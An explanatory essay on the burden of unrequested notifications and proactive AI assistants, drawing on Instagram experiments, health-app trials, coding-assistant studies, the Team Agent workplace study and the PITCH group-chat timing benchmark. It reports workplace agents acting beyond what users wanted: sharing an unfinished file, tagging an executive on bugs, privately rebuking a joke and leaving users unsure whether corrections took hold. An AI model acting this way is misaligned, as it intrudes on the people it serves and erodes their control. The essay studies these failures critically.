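Instagram found another way to cut notifications without losing visits. Its old software sent a daily digest of new stories to people who were likely to click on it, many of whom would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes an experiment in which the software withheld half of these digests at random so engineers could compare similar people who did and did not get one.

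Suppose one person has a 95 percent chance of using Instagram on a given day with or without the digest, and another has a 30 percent chance without it and a 40 percent chance with it. The first may well click on the digest more often, but it raises only the second person's chance of visiting. Instagram trained a model to estimate this increase for each person and sent digests to the people for whom it was largest. It sent substantially fewer digests, and engagement did not decline.

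Meta calls this an improved user experience but reports no user ratings. The heavy users who stopped getting redundant digests presumably didn't miss them. But a notification could make the most difference for someone who is trying to spend less time on Instagram and gives in whenever one arrives, and the model would treat that person as an ideal recipient.

Facebook provides the clearest published case of fewer notifications leading to more use in the long run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Facebook filtered out less relevant notifications, people at first spent less time on the site, but after a year they were spending more time than people without the filter. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, so a typical test would probably have made the filter look like a mistake.

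This case, in which a company eventually profited from restraint, seems to be unusual. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 26 experts, most of whom thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. The experts also suspected that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make better stories. At Pinterest, a change to badges, the small markers that show there is something new, increased daily users by 7 percent at first and still by 2.5 percent in the long run. Even Facebook's result is about time spent, which can rise without people being any happier with their notifications.

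### Varied and reworded notifications

In 2025, Instagram turned to repetition. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) explains that models trained on clicks and time spent can send people too many notifications about the same friend or the same type of post, which may feel "spammy". The new software multiplies each notification's score by a penalty of

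(1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …,

where each p is 1 if the notification resembles a recent one in some respect, such as its author or type, and 0 if it does not. Each w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the resemblance counts. If a notification repeats both the author and the type, with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, its score falls to 56 percent of what it was, and the software may not send it at all.

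Meta reports that people got significantly fewer notifications a day and clicked on a larger share of them. The weights reflect a guess about how much repetition bothers people. Engineers could have tested that guess by asking recipients, but Meta's published results cover volume and clicks.

Meta also hopes to have large language models rephrase notifications "in more varied, user-friendly ways". Nobody has reported how recipients feel about this, and it could make notifications either less or more of a burden. Clearer wording would help people decide faster whether to open a notification. But people can dismiss a familiar phrase at a glance, and if the same invitation comes in new words every day, they may have to read it each time. The click rate might then rise even though the notifications have become more of a burden.

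### A coin toss before every prompt

Health apps have the same problem as social networks, but their designers usually want to change what people do away from the phone. Many use a micro-randomized trial, in which the app repeatedly chooses at random whether to send each person a prompt.

HeartSteps, an Android app meant to get people to walk more, is a well-known example. Its first trial lasted 42 days, and the data cover 37 adults who wore activity trackers on their wrists. The app had five decision points a day, at times the participants had chosen, such as the morning commute, lunch and after dinner. At each one, it first checked whether the person was available, and sent nothing if, for instance, they were already walking.

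If the person was available, the app chose at random whether to send a suggestion and which kind. *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) gives the probabilities as 30 percent for a suggestion to walk, 30 percent for a suggestion to break up a period of sitting, and 40 percent for no suggestion. The tracker then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

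The effect of a prompt is the average number of steps people take after a prompt minus the average when the app sends none. Without the coin toss, this comparison would be misleading, because an app might send most of its prompts at lunchtime, when people walk more anyway. The toss makes prompts as likely to fall on sunny or busy days as times without a prompt are. The method also produces a lot of data from a few people, up to 7,770 decision points in this trial.

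Klasnja and colleagues (2018) found that an activity suggestion added about 35 steps to an average of 253. This 14 percent increase was not quite statistically significant. Suggestions to walk increased steps by 24 percent. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that suggestions to break up sitting had a smaller effect that was not significant.

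Thirty-five steps take about 20 seconds. With three daily prompts, the app would add about a minute of walking a day, assuming people did not walk less later to make up for it. The benefit was much larger at first, when a suggestion increased steps by 66 percent, but it shrank over the six weeks.

### Why a prompt stops working

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) gives two reasons to expect such a decline: people get used to the prompts or find them burdensome. Someone who no longer notices the prompts bears almost no burden, while someone who reads every one, resents it and stays in their chair bears a good deal. Their step counts would look the same, so step counts don't show how intrusive the prompts felt.

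The effect of prompts can also shrink because the app has worked. If a participant gets into the habit of walking after lunch every day, they take more steps even when the app sends no prompt, and the difference between prompted and unprompted times disappears. A steady effect doesn't show that people are content either, since some may get up every time and still dislike being told to.

The trial therefore gives good evidence about the benefit in Horvitz's rule, at least for the next half hour, but very little about the burden. The designers' expectations about burden have to be inferred from how often they chose to send suggestions. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) reports that they considered two suggestions a day the right number to limit burden and keep people from tuning out. The randomization would have sent an average of three a day to anyone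 who was always available. Either number may have been fine, but the step counts can't show that.

People who dislike an app the most may also be left out of the analysis. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later study that reused the HeartSteps data, excluded ten of the 37 participants because they had never interacted with the app. This was reasonable for a study of how people respond to prompts, but a study of annoyance would need to find out why those ten had ignored the app.

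The same design could measure annoyance if the app sometimes asked people how the last half hour had been, whether or not it had sent a prompt. BusyBody's users found such questions a burden, so the app would have to ask them sparingly. HeartSteps II, a year-long trial, sent participants a survey every morning. According to its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, researchers interviewed participants about their experience at the end of the study. By then, few people are likely to remember how a particular prompt felt in the second month.

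## AI assistants that speak up while people are busy

A health app has little information about what a person is doing when it sends a prompt. An assistant built into a code editor should have a better chance of picking a good moment to interrupt, because the editor records every keystroke. Researchers have tested such assistants on programmers and asked the programmers how the interruptions felt.

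### Three versions of one assistant

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Xia and colleagues had 18 computer science students each write three small Python programs, such as a budget tracker, using a different version of a GPT-4-based assistant for each program. One version replied only to chat messages and to comments in the code. Another also sent messages and edited the code unasked. The full version, Codellaborator, did all of this, but it also had its own cursor to show where it was working and could attach a conversation to a particular line of code.

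| | Replied only | Acted unasked | Codellaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to interpret a response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Disruption, from 1 to 7 | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Student's awareness of what the AI was doing, from 1 to 7 | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

Students took about 15 seconds less to make sense of each response from the assistants that acted unasked, and several said these assistants made them more efficient. But the average task took 16 minutes and 46 seconds, with no significant difference between the versions.

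Pu and colleagues conclude that Codellaborator's visible cursor and attached conversations made it less disruptive. Students rated it less disruptive than the other proactive version, but the difference was not statistically significant, and some found the cursor distracting.

The ratings also look worse than the logs. Pu and colleagues recorded 398 unrequested interventions, about 11 per session with a proactive version of the assistant. Students used 53 percent of them and ignored or missed 35 percent. The researchers counted the other 12 percent as disruptions because the student had turned to look at what the assistant did, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or undid it.

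That is little more than one disruption per session, yet students rated both proactive versions as much more disruptive than the version that only replied. One bad interruption may be enough to make a 17-minute session feel disruptive, or the messages that students ignored or used may also have disrupted them. Either way, a designer who counted only dismissals would probably have underestimated the burden.

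### What the designers took for a pause

Pu and colleagues drew their assistant's timing rules from research on interruptions, including the laboratory finding that people mind interruptions less between tasks. One rule was based on the assumption that a student who had stopped typing and moving the cursor had attention to spare. They realized that such a student might be thinking, so they made the assistant wait 30 seconds before offering help, and 30 seconds longer each time the student ignored an offer.

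The students reported that during long pauses they were thinking through a design or trying to solve a problem, and that they wanted to try on their own before getting help. The designers had assumed these pauses were a better time to step in than the students found them to be. Silence caused a similar problem for the sensors in the Pittsburgh offices.

Another rule treated a comment in the code as a possible request. Students used 69 percent of the interventions that followed comments, but this rule also caused many unwanted interruptions. One student thought of comments as "helpful little notes for myself".

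Students were more receptive after pasting in several lines of code or running the program. They used 73 percent of the interventions in the first case and 67 percent in the second. But a natural break wasn't enough on its own. Students ignored about half of the messages they got after finishing a block of code, when the assistant often wrote only to acknowledge the finished block and ask whether they needed more help.

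Debugging accounted for 26 percent of interactions with the assistants but only 7 percent of the disruptions, probably because an assistant has something useful to comment on when a program has just failed. Even so, two students opposed unrequested help after an error because they feared it would lead to more errors.

### Five days of ordinary work

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers who used a proactive assistant in their own work for five days. These developers had more at stake than students writing practice programs for a study. The assistant, part of JetBrains' code editor Fleet, offered to improve the quality of their code.

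It made 229 offers, each triggered by one of three events. The first was a vague request, in which a developer asked the editor's AI to change some code and a language model judged that the request left something out, such as the error to fix. The second was a developer rejecting an edit that the AI had proposed. The third was a commit, which saves a finished piece of work to the project's history.

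Developers opened offers most often after commits (52 percent of 155) and least often after rejected edits (31 percent of 39). They actively dismissed 62 percent of the offers after rejected edits. Kuo and colleagues had reasoned that someone who rejects an edit may still have an unsolved problem, and that a follow-up could save them from rephrasing the request. One developer said it felt "like advertisement". The opening rate stayed low throughout the five days, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be the explanation.

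Users suggested the most successful trigger. Before the field study, seven developers at JetBrains each tried a prototype on their own project for about an hour. The prototype offered help while they were formulating requests or carrying out their ideas, and they recommended adding later moments, such as after a commit. One said they reviewed code only once it felt ready. The developers also found it intrusive when the chat panel opened by itself, so the team replaced this with a small notice that people could open or dismiss. The team kept the rejected-edit trigger and tried to make its suggestions less repetitive.

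One developer in the field study found the notice annoying to dismiss and would have preferred the assistant to move straight to the chat after a failed edit.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that suggestions work better at natural breaks than in the middle of a task, but their figures only partly support this. Developers opened 46 percent of the offers that followed a vague request, which comes in the middle of a task, and dismissed just 23 percent. There were 35 such offers, too few to tell whether developers open them less often than offers made after commits.

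One of the two mid-task triggers came just after the developer had asked the AI for help, and the other came just after they had rejected an edit from it. A rejected edit is fairly good evidence that a developer doesn't want more help from the AI, regardless of timing.

Developers can also open an offer without being glad of it. Only 27 percent of them rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable. One complained that the assistant had summarized a commit and presented the developer's own changes as suggestions.

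In the field study, developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to accept or copy suggested code in chats that began with an unrequested offer, compared with 101.4 seconds in chats they started themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that suggestions are easier to understand when they fit what the developer is doing.

But about 85 percent of the suggestions in the proactive chats were patches that developers could apply directly, compared with 58 percent in the other chats. The rest were example snippets, which the researchers acknowledge probably take longer to adapt. Developers may also have started chats themselves when they had harder questions. The measurement also left out suggestions that developers read and rejected, which may account for much of the burden.

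### An agent in the team chat

An assistant in a code editor usually affects one person, while an agent in a team chat can embarrass somebody in front of colleagues. Qadri and colleagues studied Team Agent, the workplace agent that posted a link to an unfinished poster. They don't name the company where the study took place, but they all work at Google and include the agent's developers.

More than 20 teams used Team Agent over five months, in conversations totaling more than 41,000 turns. It could take part in chats, edit documents, file bugs, schedule meetings, message people privately and comment on how they communicated. The developers made it proactive in many ways, partly to see how people would react.

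Three researchers who had not helped design the agent interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams in June and July 2026. The developers saw only the final findings and anonymized quotations, and the interviewers told people this to encourage them to be frank. Some may still have held back, since the interviewers and developers worked for the same company. The interviewers looked for people with good and bad opinions of the agent, so the interviews show what can happen but not how often it does.

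Some of the agent's failures mainly distracted people. It once covered a team's documents with comments about things that supposedly needed updating. Developers arrived the next morning to a stream of notifications that took them away from their work. The agent often mistook differences between successive versions of a document for contradictions.

In another team, Team Agent tagged a vice-president in 16 software bugs, which an executive wouldn't normally deal with. A member of the team told this story, so we don't know how much the vice-president minded. The notifications may have taken only a few minutes to clear, but they could have made the team look careless.

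The agent also mistook lively discussion for conflict. When colleagues were debating something in the chat, it would say they seemed to be talking about different things and ask if they wanted to meet. One interviewee said they were "doing fine discussing right here in the chat". Another said the offer creates a social obligation, because someone now has to turn down a meeting with a colleague even though neither of them wanted to meet.

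Horvitz assumed that a needless question usually does less harm than a needless action. This assumption is less likely to hold in a group, because refusing to meet a colleague may seem unfriendly, whereas a developer can dismiss a pop-up without offending anyone.

Even a small reaction from the agent could be disruptive. One interviewee said that when somebody asked for help and Team Agent responded, colleagues assumed the problem was being handled and said nothing, so the person got only the agent's unhelpful reply.

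Some of the burden came from the agent's presence rather than from any particular message. Several interviewees felt watched, and one compared the agent to Big Brother. Some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without it. Low activity in the logs could therefore mean that people had started to avoid the agent, as can happen with a camera in an older person's home.

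### Why consent forms weren't enough

Every member of a team signed a consent form before Team Agent joined. Teams could restrict the agent's private messages to an approved list of people, and anyone could add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it. But one interviewee who disliked its private messages couldn't remember anyone on the team "saying we accept being DM'd by it". Another felt the agent had been "thrust upon us".

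Qadri and colleagues point out that the approved list depended on how well the administrator set it up and explained it to the team. There are other likely reasons the forms didn't settle the matter. If everyone has to sign before a team can use the agent, a person who refuses may feel they are holding up their colleagues. People also signed before seeing what the agent would do, and someone can agree to have an agent in the chat without expecting it to criticize their jokes.

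The tag helped only people who anticipated the problem. The person who made the poster could have used it, but only after realizing that the agent might share the file.

### Earning the right to act unasked

Some interviewees thought an agent should earn its freedom to act unasked, and one compared this to giving a junior colleague easy tasks before harder ones. Team Agent had broad powers from the start, and one interviewee complained that it "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". A team might instead let an agent act only on request at first, then allow small unasked actions that are easy to correct, and allow more once those have gone well.

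In terms of Horvitz's rule, this means starting with a high threshold and lowering it as evidence comes in. Early mistakes are then rarer and less serious, and the team learns how often the agent is right. One team did this unprompted by limiting Team Agent to low-stakes tasks in its internal chat, where people could correct it.

Success at one kind of work is weak evidence of success at another. An interviewee noted that agents can be great at debugging and still get social norms wrong, a combination that is unusual in people. An agent that has filed a hundred bugs correctly may have earned the right to file more, but not to comment on anyone's tone. A team would also have to decide whose approval counts, since one member may think the agent has earned the right to do something that still bothers another.

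People also need to know whether the agent has taken in a correction. One interviewee said Team Agent agreed when told to respond less, but the interviewee had no idea where it had stored the instruction.

### The same behavior, liked and disliked

An engineering lead told Team Agent to stop talking in a team channel. It replied in a private message that it would have preferred to be criticized in private. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot, and the interviewee who described this thought such messages encouraged good behavior. But when the agent privately objected to a sarcastic joke in another team, an interviewee there was "freaked" out. A third person felt they had to be positive all the time to avoid complaints from it.

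Interviewees were just as divided about the agent's personality. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, and a member said they trusted it more because it was sociable. Another interviewee had "never imagined it was going to try to be my friend".

Circumstances explain some of the disagreement. One interviewee welcomed a suggestion to hold a meeting when a chat exchange had dragged on. That is a better reason to meet than a healthy debate. A person can also find the same agent both valuable and burdensome. The interviewee who described the morning of needless comments also called Team Agent a "lifesaver".

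People's general attitudes to AI may matter too. *Jarvis* (2026) describes an agent that speaks up in meetings. Of the 23 people who tried it, 14 thought it intervened about the right amount, five too much and four too little. The average rating was almost exactly "about right", even though nine people disagreed. Participants who used a voice assistant at least monthly were considerably more willing to have the agent in their own meetings than those who never used one.

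### When people would rather hear from the system

Staying silent can also be a mistake. In *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), 45 employees of a car company sat in a mock-up of a car and gave a voice assistant tasks with several steps. In one task, the assistant had to find an address in an email, plan the route and add a charging stop if the battery would run low.

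One version of the assistant clicked, showed on the screen that it was planning, and then said nothing until it had an answer. The other reported a step or a result every five seconds. The responses followed a script, and both versions took 26 seconds for the shorter task and 45 for the longer one. Half the time, participants also had to keep a simulated car in its lane by clicking a mouse.

Kirmayr and colleagues found that workload was about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale with the progress reports, mainly because people were less frustrated. They had expected the reports to increase workload by giving people more to attend to. Participants also rated the assistant about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale, although it took just as long.

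The researchers therefore overestimated the burden, but we can't calculate by how much because they predicted that workload would rise without estimating the increase.

The result doesn't show that people enjoy hearing from an assistant unprompted, because the participants had asked for the task, though not for the reports. The silent version also gave a longer answer at the end, so people may have been comparing several small pieces of information with one large one. One participant said the information was the same but "a complete dump is harder to absorb". Distraction is also less dangerous for people clicking a mouse in a stationary car than for people driving in traffic.

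In interviews, participants disagreed about what the assistant should do when they were busy. One found repeated statements annoying during a podcast, while others wanted to hear the reports even with music on. Many asked for a way to mute it. *When2Talk* (2026) describes a similar disagreement among passengers about whether a car should comment on road events. One passenger didn't need to hear about things that were obvious through the windshield. Another felt that silence removed "useful evidence that the system detected the event".

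The people in the mock-up car wanted the assistant to report a lot at first and less once it had proved reliable. Some of Team Agent's users wanted little unasked activity at first and more later. These preferences are compatible because checking matters most before people trust a system. Progress reports help them check it, while unasked actions add to what they have to check.

### Help that implies a person needs it

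Harari and Amir found that unrequested help can threaten people's sense of competence. Timing probably has little to do with this, since participants imagined the same client presentation whether or not they had asked for help. They chose a presentation partly because other people judge it, which puts the presenter's competence at stake. An uninvited offer can imply that the person can't manage alone, and may do so even during a coffee break.

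People also found requested help from ChatGPT more threatening than requested help from a colleague. Harari and Amir had predicted this, because people usually return favors and can't return one to ChatGPT as they could to a colleague. If this explanation is right, AI help may feel somewhat threatening even when the user chooses the moment and the task.

More capable assistants could make the problem worse. Harari and Amir cite a study by Diebel and colleagues (2024), who found that proactive AI support can lower people's self-esteem about their competence, particularly when the AI appears very knowledgeable. Improving an assistant's knowledge could then make its help more useful but its interventions more burdensome.

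One student who used Codellaborator felt less ownership of the code the more the assistant did unasked. Another was "extremely uncomfortable" with so much automation because the result didn't feel like their own code. But the same student said they would love to have such a tool and called the discomfort "my own problem". Someone who thinks this way might give the assistant a good rating and not mention the discomfort. A different student said they weren't emotionally attached to their code.

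Players had a similar reaction to PEARL, an assistant for a video game. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) reports that four of the ten players disliked getting help they hadn't asked for. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked PEARL's explanations when they had requested them. One player complained that PEARL commented on every change before they had finished, and another said that it gave the answer before they had asked. Waiting would have helped the first player, but not necessarily the second, who may have wanted to work out the answer alone.

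### What a better moment can fix

In Horvitz's rule, interrupting at a better moment can reduce C, the burden of unwanted help, because the person loses less by looking up. It can also increase p, the chance that they want the help.

Either explanation could account for why the JetBrains developers opened so many offers after commits, and the opening rates can't distinguish between the two. One developer said they were "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code", which suggests that they particularly wanted a review at that point. If that was the main reason, developers might be much less likely to open an unrelated offer at the same moment, such as one to update the editor.

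Waiting for a break can also reduce C a lot for one person and very little for another. Suppose an unrequested code suggestion has a burden C of 4 for two programmers in the middle of a task. For Ana, 3 of this comes from the interruption and 1 from feeling corrected. For Ben, these numbers are reversed. If waiting for a break removes two thirds of the interruption's burden, C falls to 2 for Ana but only to about 3.3 for Ben.

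If each of them gets a benefit of 4 from help they want, the assistant should now offer help to Ana when p is above 0.33 and to Ben when p is above 0.45. A designer who tested the timing on Ana and used her threshold for both would interrupt Ben too often. At p = 0.4, each offer has an expected value of 0.4 for her and −0.4 for him. None of these studies measured this division of the burden, so we don't know whether most programmers are more like Ana or Ben.

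*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) reports that models frequently speak too early in group chats and that the same message can suit several points in a conversation, so assistants often have room to wait. But waiting for a lull in the chat would have done little to prevent most of Team Agent's failures. The vice-president would still have been the wrong person to tag, and the colleagues who were debating still wouldn't have wanted a meeting.

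The poster's maker might have welcomed the link once the poster was finished. To wait until then, the agent would have had to recognize that a file in the shared folder was not ready to share. Its one hint was that the maker had just told the team they couldn't wait to show them the poster.

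## When an AI should add a message to a group chat

Team Agent's users complained about both the content and the timing of its messages, so their accounts don't show how well an AI judges timing alone. *When Should AI Chime In?* isolates timing by giving a model a finished message and asking only when to post it. The paper introduces PITCH, an October 2026 benchmark that compares models' choices with those of the people in the chat.

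### How PITCH works

The researchers recruited 89 people, many of them from universities, to chat by text in groups of two to four for 15 to 25 minutes. In 14 of the 35 chats, people planned something together, such as a three-day trip. In the other 21, they discussed a research question, usually about AI or computing. The chats were unscripted, and no AI took part.

Afterward, the participants reread their chat and wrote messages that an AI could usefully have added. They could use a search tool and have an AI help them draft. One message told a group planning a trip to Boston where to find cheap lobster rolls. Their 384 messages were typically 67 words long, while a typical turn in the chats was 10 words.

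The group members then chose an ideal turn for each message, the turn after which it would best appear. They also marked an acceptable window, from the earliest turn at which the message would be relevant to the last at which it would still be useful. They could instead say that the message should not appear at all. Finally, they looked at one another's answers and could revise their own, but they kept 85 percent of the ideal turns they reconsidered. The whole process produced 1,091 judgments.

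Before testing any models, the researchers used software to remove phrases such as "as you mentioned earlier", which would have revealed where a message belonged.

### Participants and onlookers

A chat transcript doesn't show when participants would have welcomed an extra message. Many earlier tests of timing relied instead on outside readers, language models or invented chats.

Onlookers can be poor judges of how other people feel. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people who had labeled the emotions in their own posts. Other people and five language models then guessed the labels. Guesses were scored from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missing emotions or wrongly adding them. People of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, people who differed from the writer scored 0.28, and the models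 scored 0.40.

Onlookers may also miss what makes a moment good or bad for the person being interrupted. For *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents*, Edwards, Doyle and colleagues (2024) showed 80 people videos of someone playing Tetris while a synthetic voice asked the player questions. One version of the voice spoke at moments that suited an interruption, and the other avoided those moments. The viewers rated the timing of the two about equally. A player might well have noticed the difference, but only viewers gave ratings.

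PITCH avoids this problem by asking the people who were in the chat. They still had to imagine the message arriving, because no AI had posted it.

### Scoring one message

Suppose Maya, Tom and Lucy plan a day trip in a chat of 50 turns, and the message is that the last ferry back leaves at six. Maya's ideal turn is 24, and her window runs from 22 to 28. Tom's ideal turn is 26, with a window from 24 to 31. Lucy's is 24, with a window from 20 to 27. This is how PITCH would score four possible placements:

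| Message posted after | Matches someone's ideal turn | In someone's window | In everyone's window | Friends who would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 12 | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |
| Turn 21 | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| Turn 25 | No | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Turn 26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |

Posting after turn 12 is too early for all three friends. All three would accept a message after turn 25, but it misses every ideal turn, so requiring a match with an ideal turn is a rather harsh test. Requiring only that a message land in someone's window is a rather easy test, because a message after turn 21 would pass even though Maya and Tom would find it too early.

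### Live decisions and hindsight

The researchers tested 15 models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, under three conditions. In the live condition, the chat appeared one turn at a time and the model answered whether to post the message now, with its first yes being final. In the second condition, the model could see the next five turns before deciding. In the third, it saw the whole chat and picked the best turn.

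The researchers also had laypeople do the live task. These are the average results, with a randomly chosen turn for comparison:

| | Someone's ideal turn | Someone's window | Everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, whole chat visible | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models, five turns ahead visible | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Laypeople, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
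| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

The last column covers only the 296 messages for which the participants' windows overlapped.

With the whole chat available, including how it turned out, the models could generally identify where a message belonged about as well as the participants could. On average, the models' choice fell within the windows of 76.8 percent of the group. Each participant's ideal turn, scored the same way against the rest of the group, averaged 76.1 percent.

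When deciding live, the models posted too early. In 46.4 percent of cases, the message came before any participant's window had opened, and in only 1.0 percent it came after every window had closed. On average, the models posted 27 percent of the way through the chat, while participants preferred 49 percent. In a chat of the median length, 52 turns, the models would post at about turn 14, while participants would prefer about turn 26.

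Laypeople placed messages too early less often, in 39.7 percent of cases, but the comparison favors them. They could earn a bonus of up to two dollars for placing messages inside somebody's window. The researchers also discarded data from people who seemed to pick the first available turns without reading, but kept the results of models that posted very early. The paper gives two counts of the laypeople's placements, 192 and 331. With either count, their lead on ideal turns could plausibly be due to chance.

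Averages also hide large differences between models. The best one in the live condition, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched an ideal turn 32.8 percent of the time, well above the laypeople. The worst, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, did so 6.2 percent of the time. Most of the models tested did worse than the laypeople, but the results don't show that people are better at this than AI in general.

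### Relevance is not permission

The researchers used another language model to classify 4,349 written justifications that models gave for deciding to post. In 92.8 percent, the only reason given was that the message was relevant. In 7.0 percent, the reason was that this was the right moment, and in 0.14 percent, or about six cases, the model considered waiting for a better one.

Relevance is a reason to post a message at some point, but not necessarily now. Horvitz's rule compares acting with doing nothing, whereas an assistant in a chat can also act later. Let v be the value of posting now and w the value of posting at a better moment, which comes with probability q. If the message is worthless when that moment never comes, the assistant should wait whenever

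q × w > v.

Suppose someone in the Boston group mentions the city for the first time. The lobster message is worth 1 now and would be worth 4 once the group starts discussing where to eat. If the chance of that discussion is 60 percent, waiting is worth 2.4, so the assistant should wait. If the chance is 20 percent, waiting is worth 0.8, so it should post now. An assistant that checks only whether v is positive will post immediately in both cases.

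The 0.14 percent figure covers only justifications for posting, so it doesn't show that models almost never think about waiting. A model that considered waiting and decided to wait would have answered no, and the figure would exclude its reasoning. Models' written reasoning also may not reflect what determined their answer.

### Errors that come from the task

Models probably post too early partly because they are asked at every turn whether to post. Suppose the first window for posting opens at turn 20, and a model has a 5 percent chance of posting by mistake at each of the 19 turns before it. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that it posts too early is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 percent. Suppose also that the window lasts six turns and the model has only a 50 percent chance of posting at each of them. If it has not posted before the window opens, it has a 1.6 percent chance of missing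 the whole window.

This imaginary model would be premature in 62 percent of cases and late in under 1 percent, even though it is right 95 percent of the time before the window opens and half the time afterward. The lopsided results in PITCH are therefore weaker evidence of impatience than they appear. Laypeople who faced the same series of questions were also premature far more often than late, as one would expect if they simply found the timing hard.

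An assistant in a real chat faces this problem too, because it can't take back a message that people have read. The remedy may be a stricter threshold for posting rather than a better understanding of what people want.

The wording of the task may have made matters worse. The researchers told each model that it had information that could help the group and asked whether to insert it "now". They did not mention that interrupting people has a downside, or that a model that said no would get another chance. A person given these instructions might also assume that they were supposed to add the message.

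Telling models to hold back doesn't always work, though. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on eight-message excerpts from group chats, with instructions to stay silent when the conversation was flowing well without them. Llama 3.3 70B still spoke at 75 percent of the turns where it should have been silent, while Qwen3-8B never spoke. A language model wrote the chats and decided when the AI should speak, so the results don't show what real people would have wanted, but they suggest that models can differ greatly under the same instructions.

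A general habit of answering yes is a less likely explanation. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that five models leaned toward "no" when he turned English either-or questions about legal texts into yes-or-no questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some newer models lean strongly toward yes and others strongly toward no, and *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also reports widespread but differing biases in ten leading models. A bias toward yes could explain why a particular model posts early, but it probably doesn't explain why models do so on average.

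Seeing five turns further ahead helped only slightly, but knowing the future may still matter. When models posted before an ideal turn, they did so by about 15 turns on average, so five more turns would often not have revealed the better moment. When models could see the whole chat, they knew what came next, but they also compared all the turns instead of judging them one by one. To separate these effects, researchers could show a model only the chat so far and ask it to compare posting now with waiting. The PITCH researchers suggest testing other prompts but have not reported doing so.

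### What the participants judged

PITCH participants placed the messages after their chat had ended, so they knew that the group would discuss food at turn 30, information the live models didn't have. Their choices describe well when a message would have fitted best, but they are a poor standard for what anyone could have known at turn 14. A real message from an AI might also have changed the rest of the conversation.

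The participants also often disagreed, choosing the same ideal turn for only 30 percent of messages. For one message in ten, their earliest and latest choices were at least 19 turns apart. Some disagreements arose because a message could be useful twice. For example, a suggestion about snacks fitted both when food first came up and when the group returned to it much later. People agreed more about which turns were acceptable, and 77 percent of messages had at least one turn that everyone accepted.

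More importantly for intrusiveness, nobody rated how annoying a badly timed message would be. The windows show when a message was relevant and useful. A message outside them might be merely useless, since skimming past 67 words about lobster rolls takes a few seconds. The same message could be much more irritating if it derailed an argument that was about to be settled.

The models did not estimate annoyance either. PITCH therefore measures timing but not burden, so a premature post doesn't show whether the model underestimated the burden, gave it too little weight or never considered it.

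The benchmark also includes few messages that people didn't want, because participants wrote messages they thought would help. Only 4 percent of the judgments were against showing a message. An assistant that writes its own messages will presumably produce more bad ones, as Team Agent did.

Each message was also judged on its own. If an assistant had posted all 384, it would have added one long message for roughly every six turns people typed. Even if each had come at a time that suited everyone, the group might have wanted the assistant to leave.

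### Silence and usefulness

Some AI systems stay silent when they should speak. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, tested voice models that can listen and talk at the same time. They played the models recordings of a person talking about everyday topics, with one sentence changed to a direct question, a false claim or a plan to do something dangerous. Direct questions and pauses often prompted the models to speak, but false claims and dangerous plans had little effect.

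When the researchers left ten seconds of silence after a dangerous plan, two of the models often spoke, but only 4 percent of one model's replies and 7 percent of the other's contained a warning. Almost anyone would accept an interruption that stopped them from hurting themselves. These models seem to respond to a pause without recognizing a good reason to speak, while the models in PITCH had a reason to speak but did so too soon.

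An assistant can also be useful even if its timing is imperfect. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four or five baseball fans predicted game results in short text chats. In half the trials, an AI agent looked up facts and posted them unasked. Groups picked the winner 76.4 percent of the time with the agent and 60.0 percent without it. The agent made no significant difference to their predictions of total runs.

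The agent wrote 18 percent of the messages in its chats, but people posted as often as they did without it, so it doesn't seem to have displaced their messages. Most of the researchers work for Unanimous AI, a company that builds this kind of software. The results concern the benefit of unasked messages, and fans with four and a half minutes to make a prediction may welcome a statistic more than people in other chats would.

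### Raising a hand first

An assistant can also let the group determine when it speaks. The meeting agent in *Jarvis* speaks aloud when people misstate or can't recall a fact in a shared document. A language model looks for these problems, but separate rules determine whether the agent speaks. Normally, it speaks only if it has detected the same problem twice and the group hasn't fixed it in the meantime.

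These rules make the system wait instead of relying on the model to do so. In simulated meetings, Jarvis stayed silent 97 percent of the time after speakers had corrected their own mistakes. Without the rules, it stayed silent only 16 percent of the time and usually spoke before the speakers could correct themselves. But Jarvis also failed to respond to 166 of 720 false claims that nobody corrected, in 44 cases because it was waiting for a second detection that never came.

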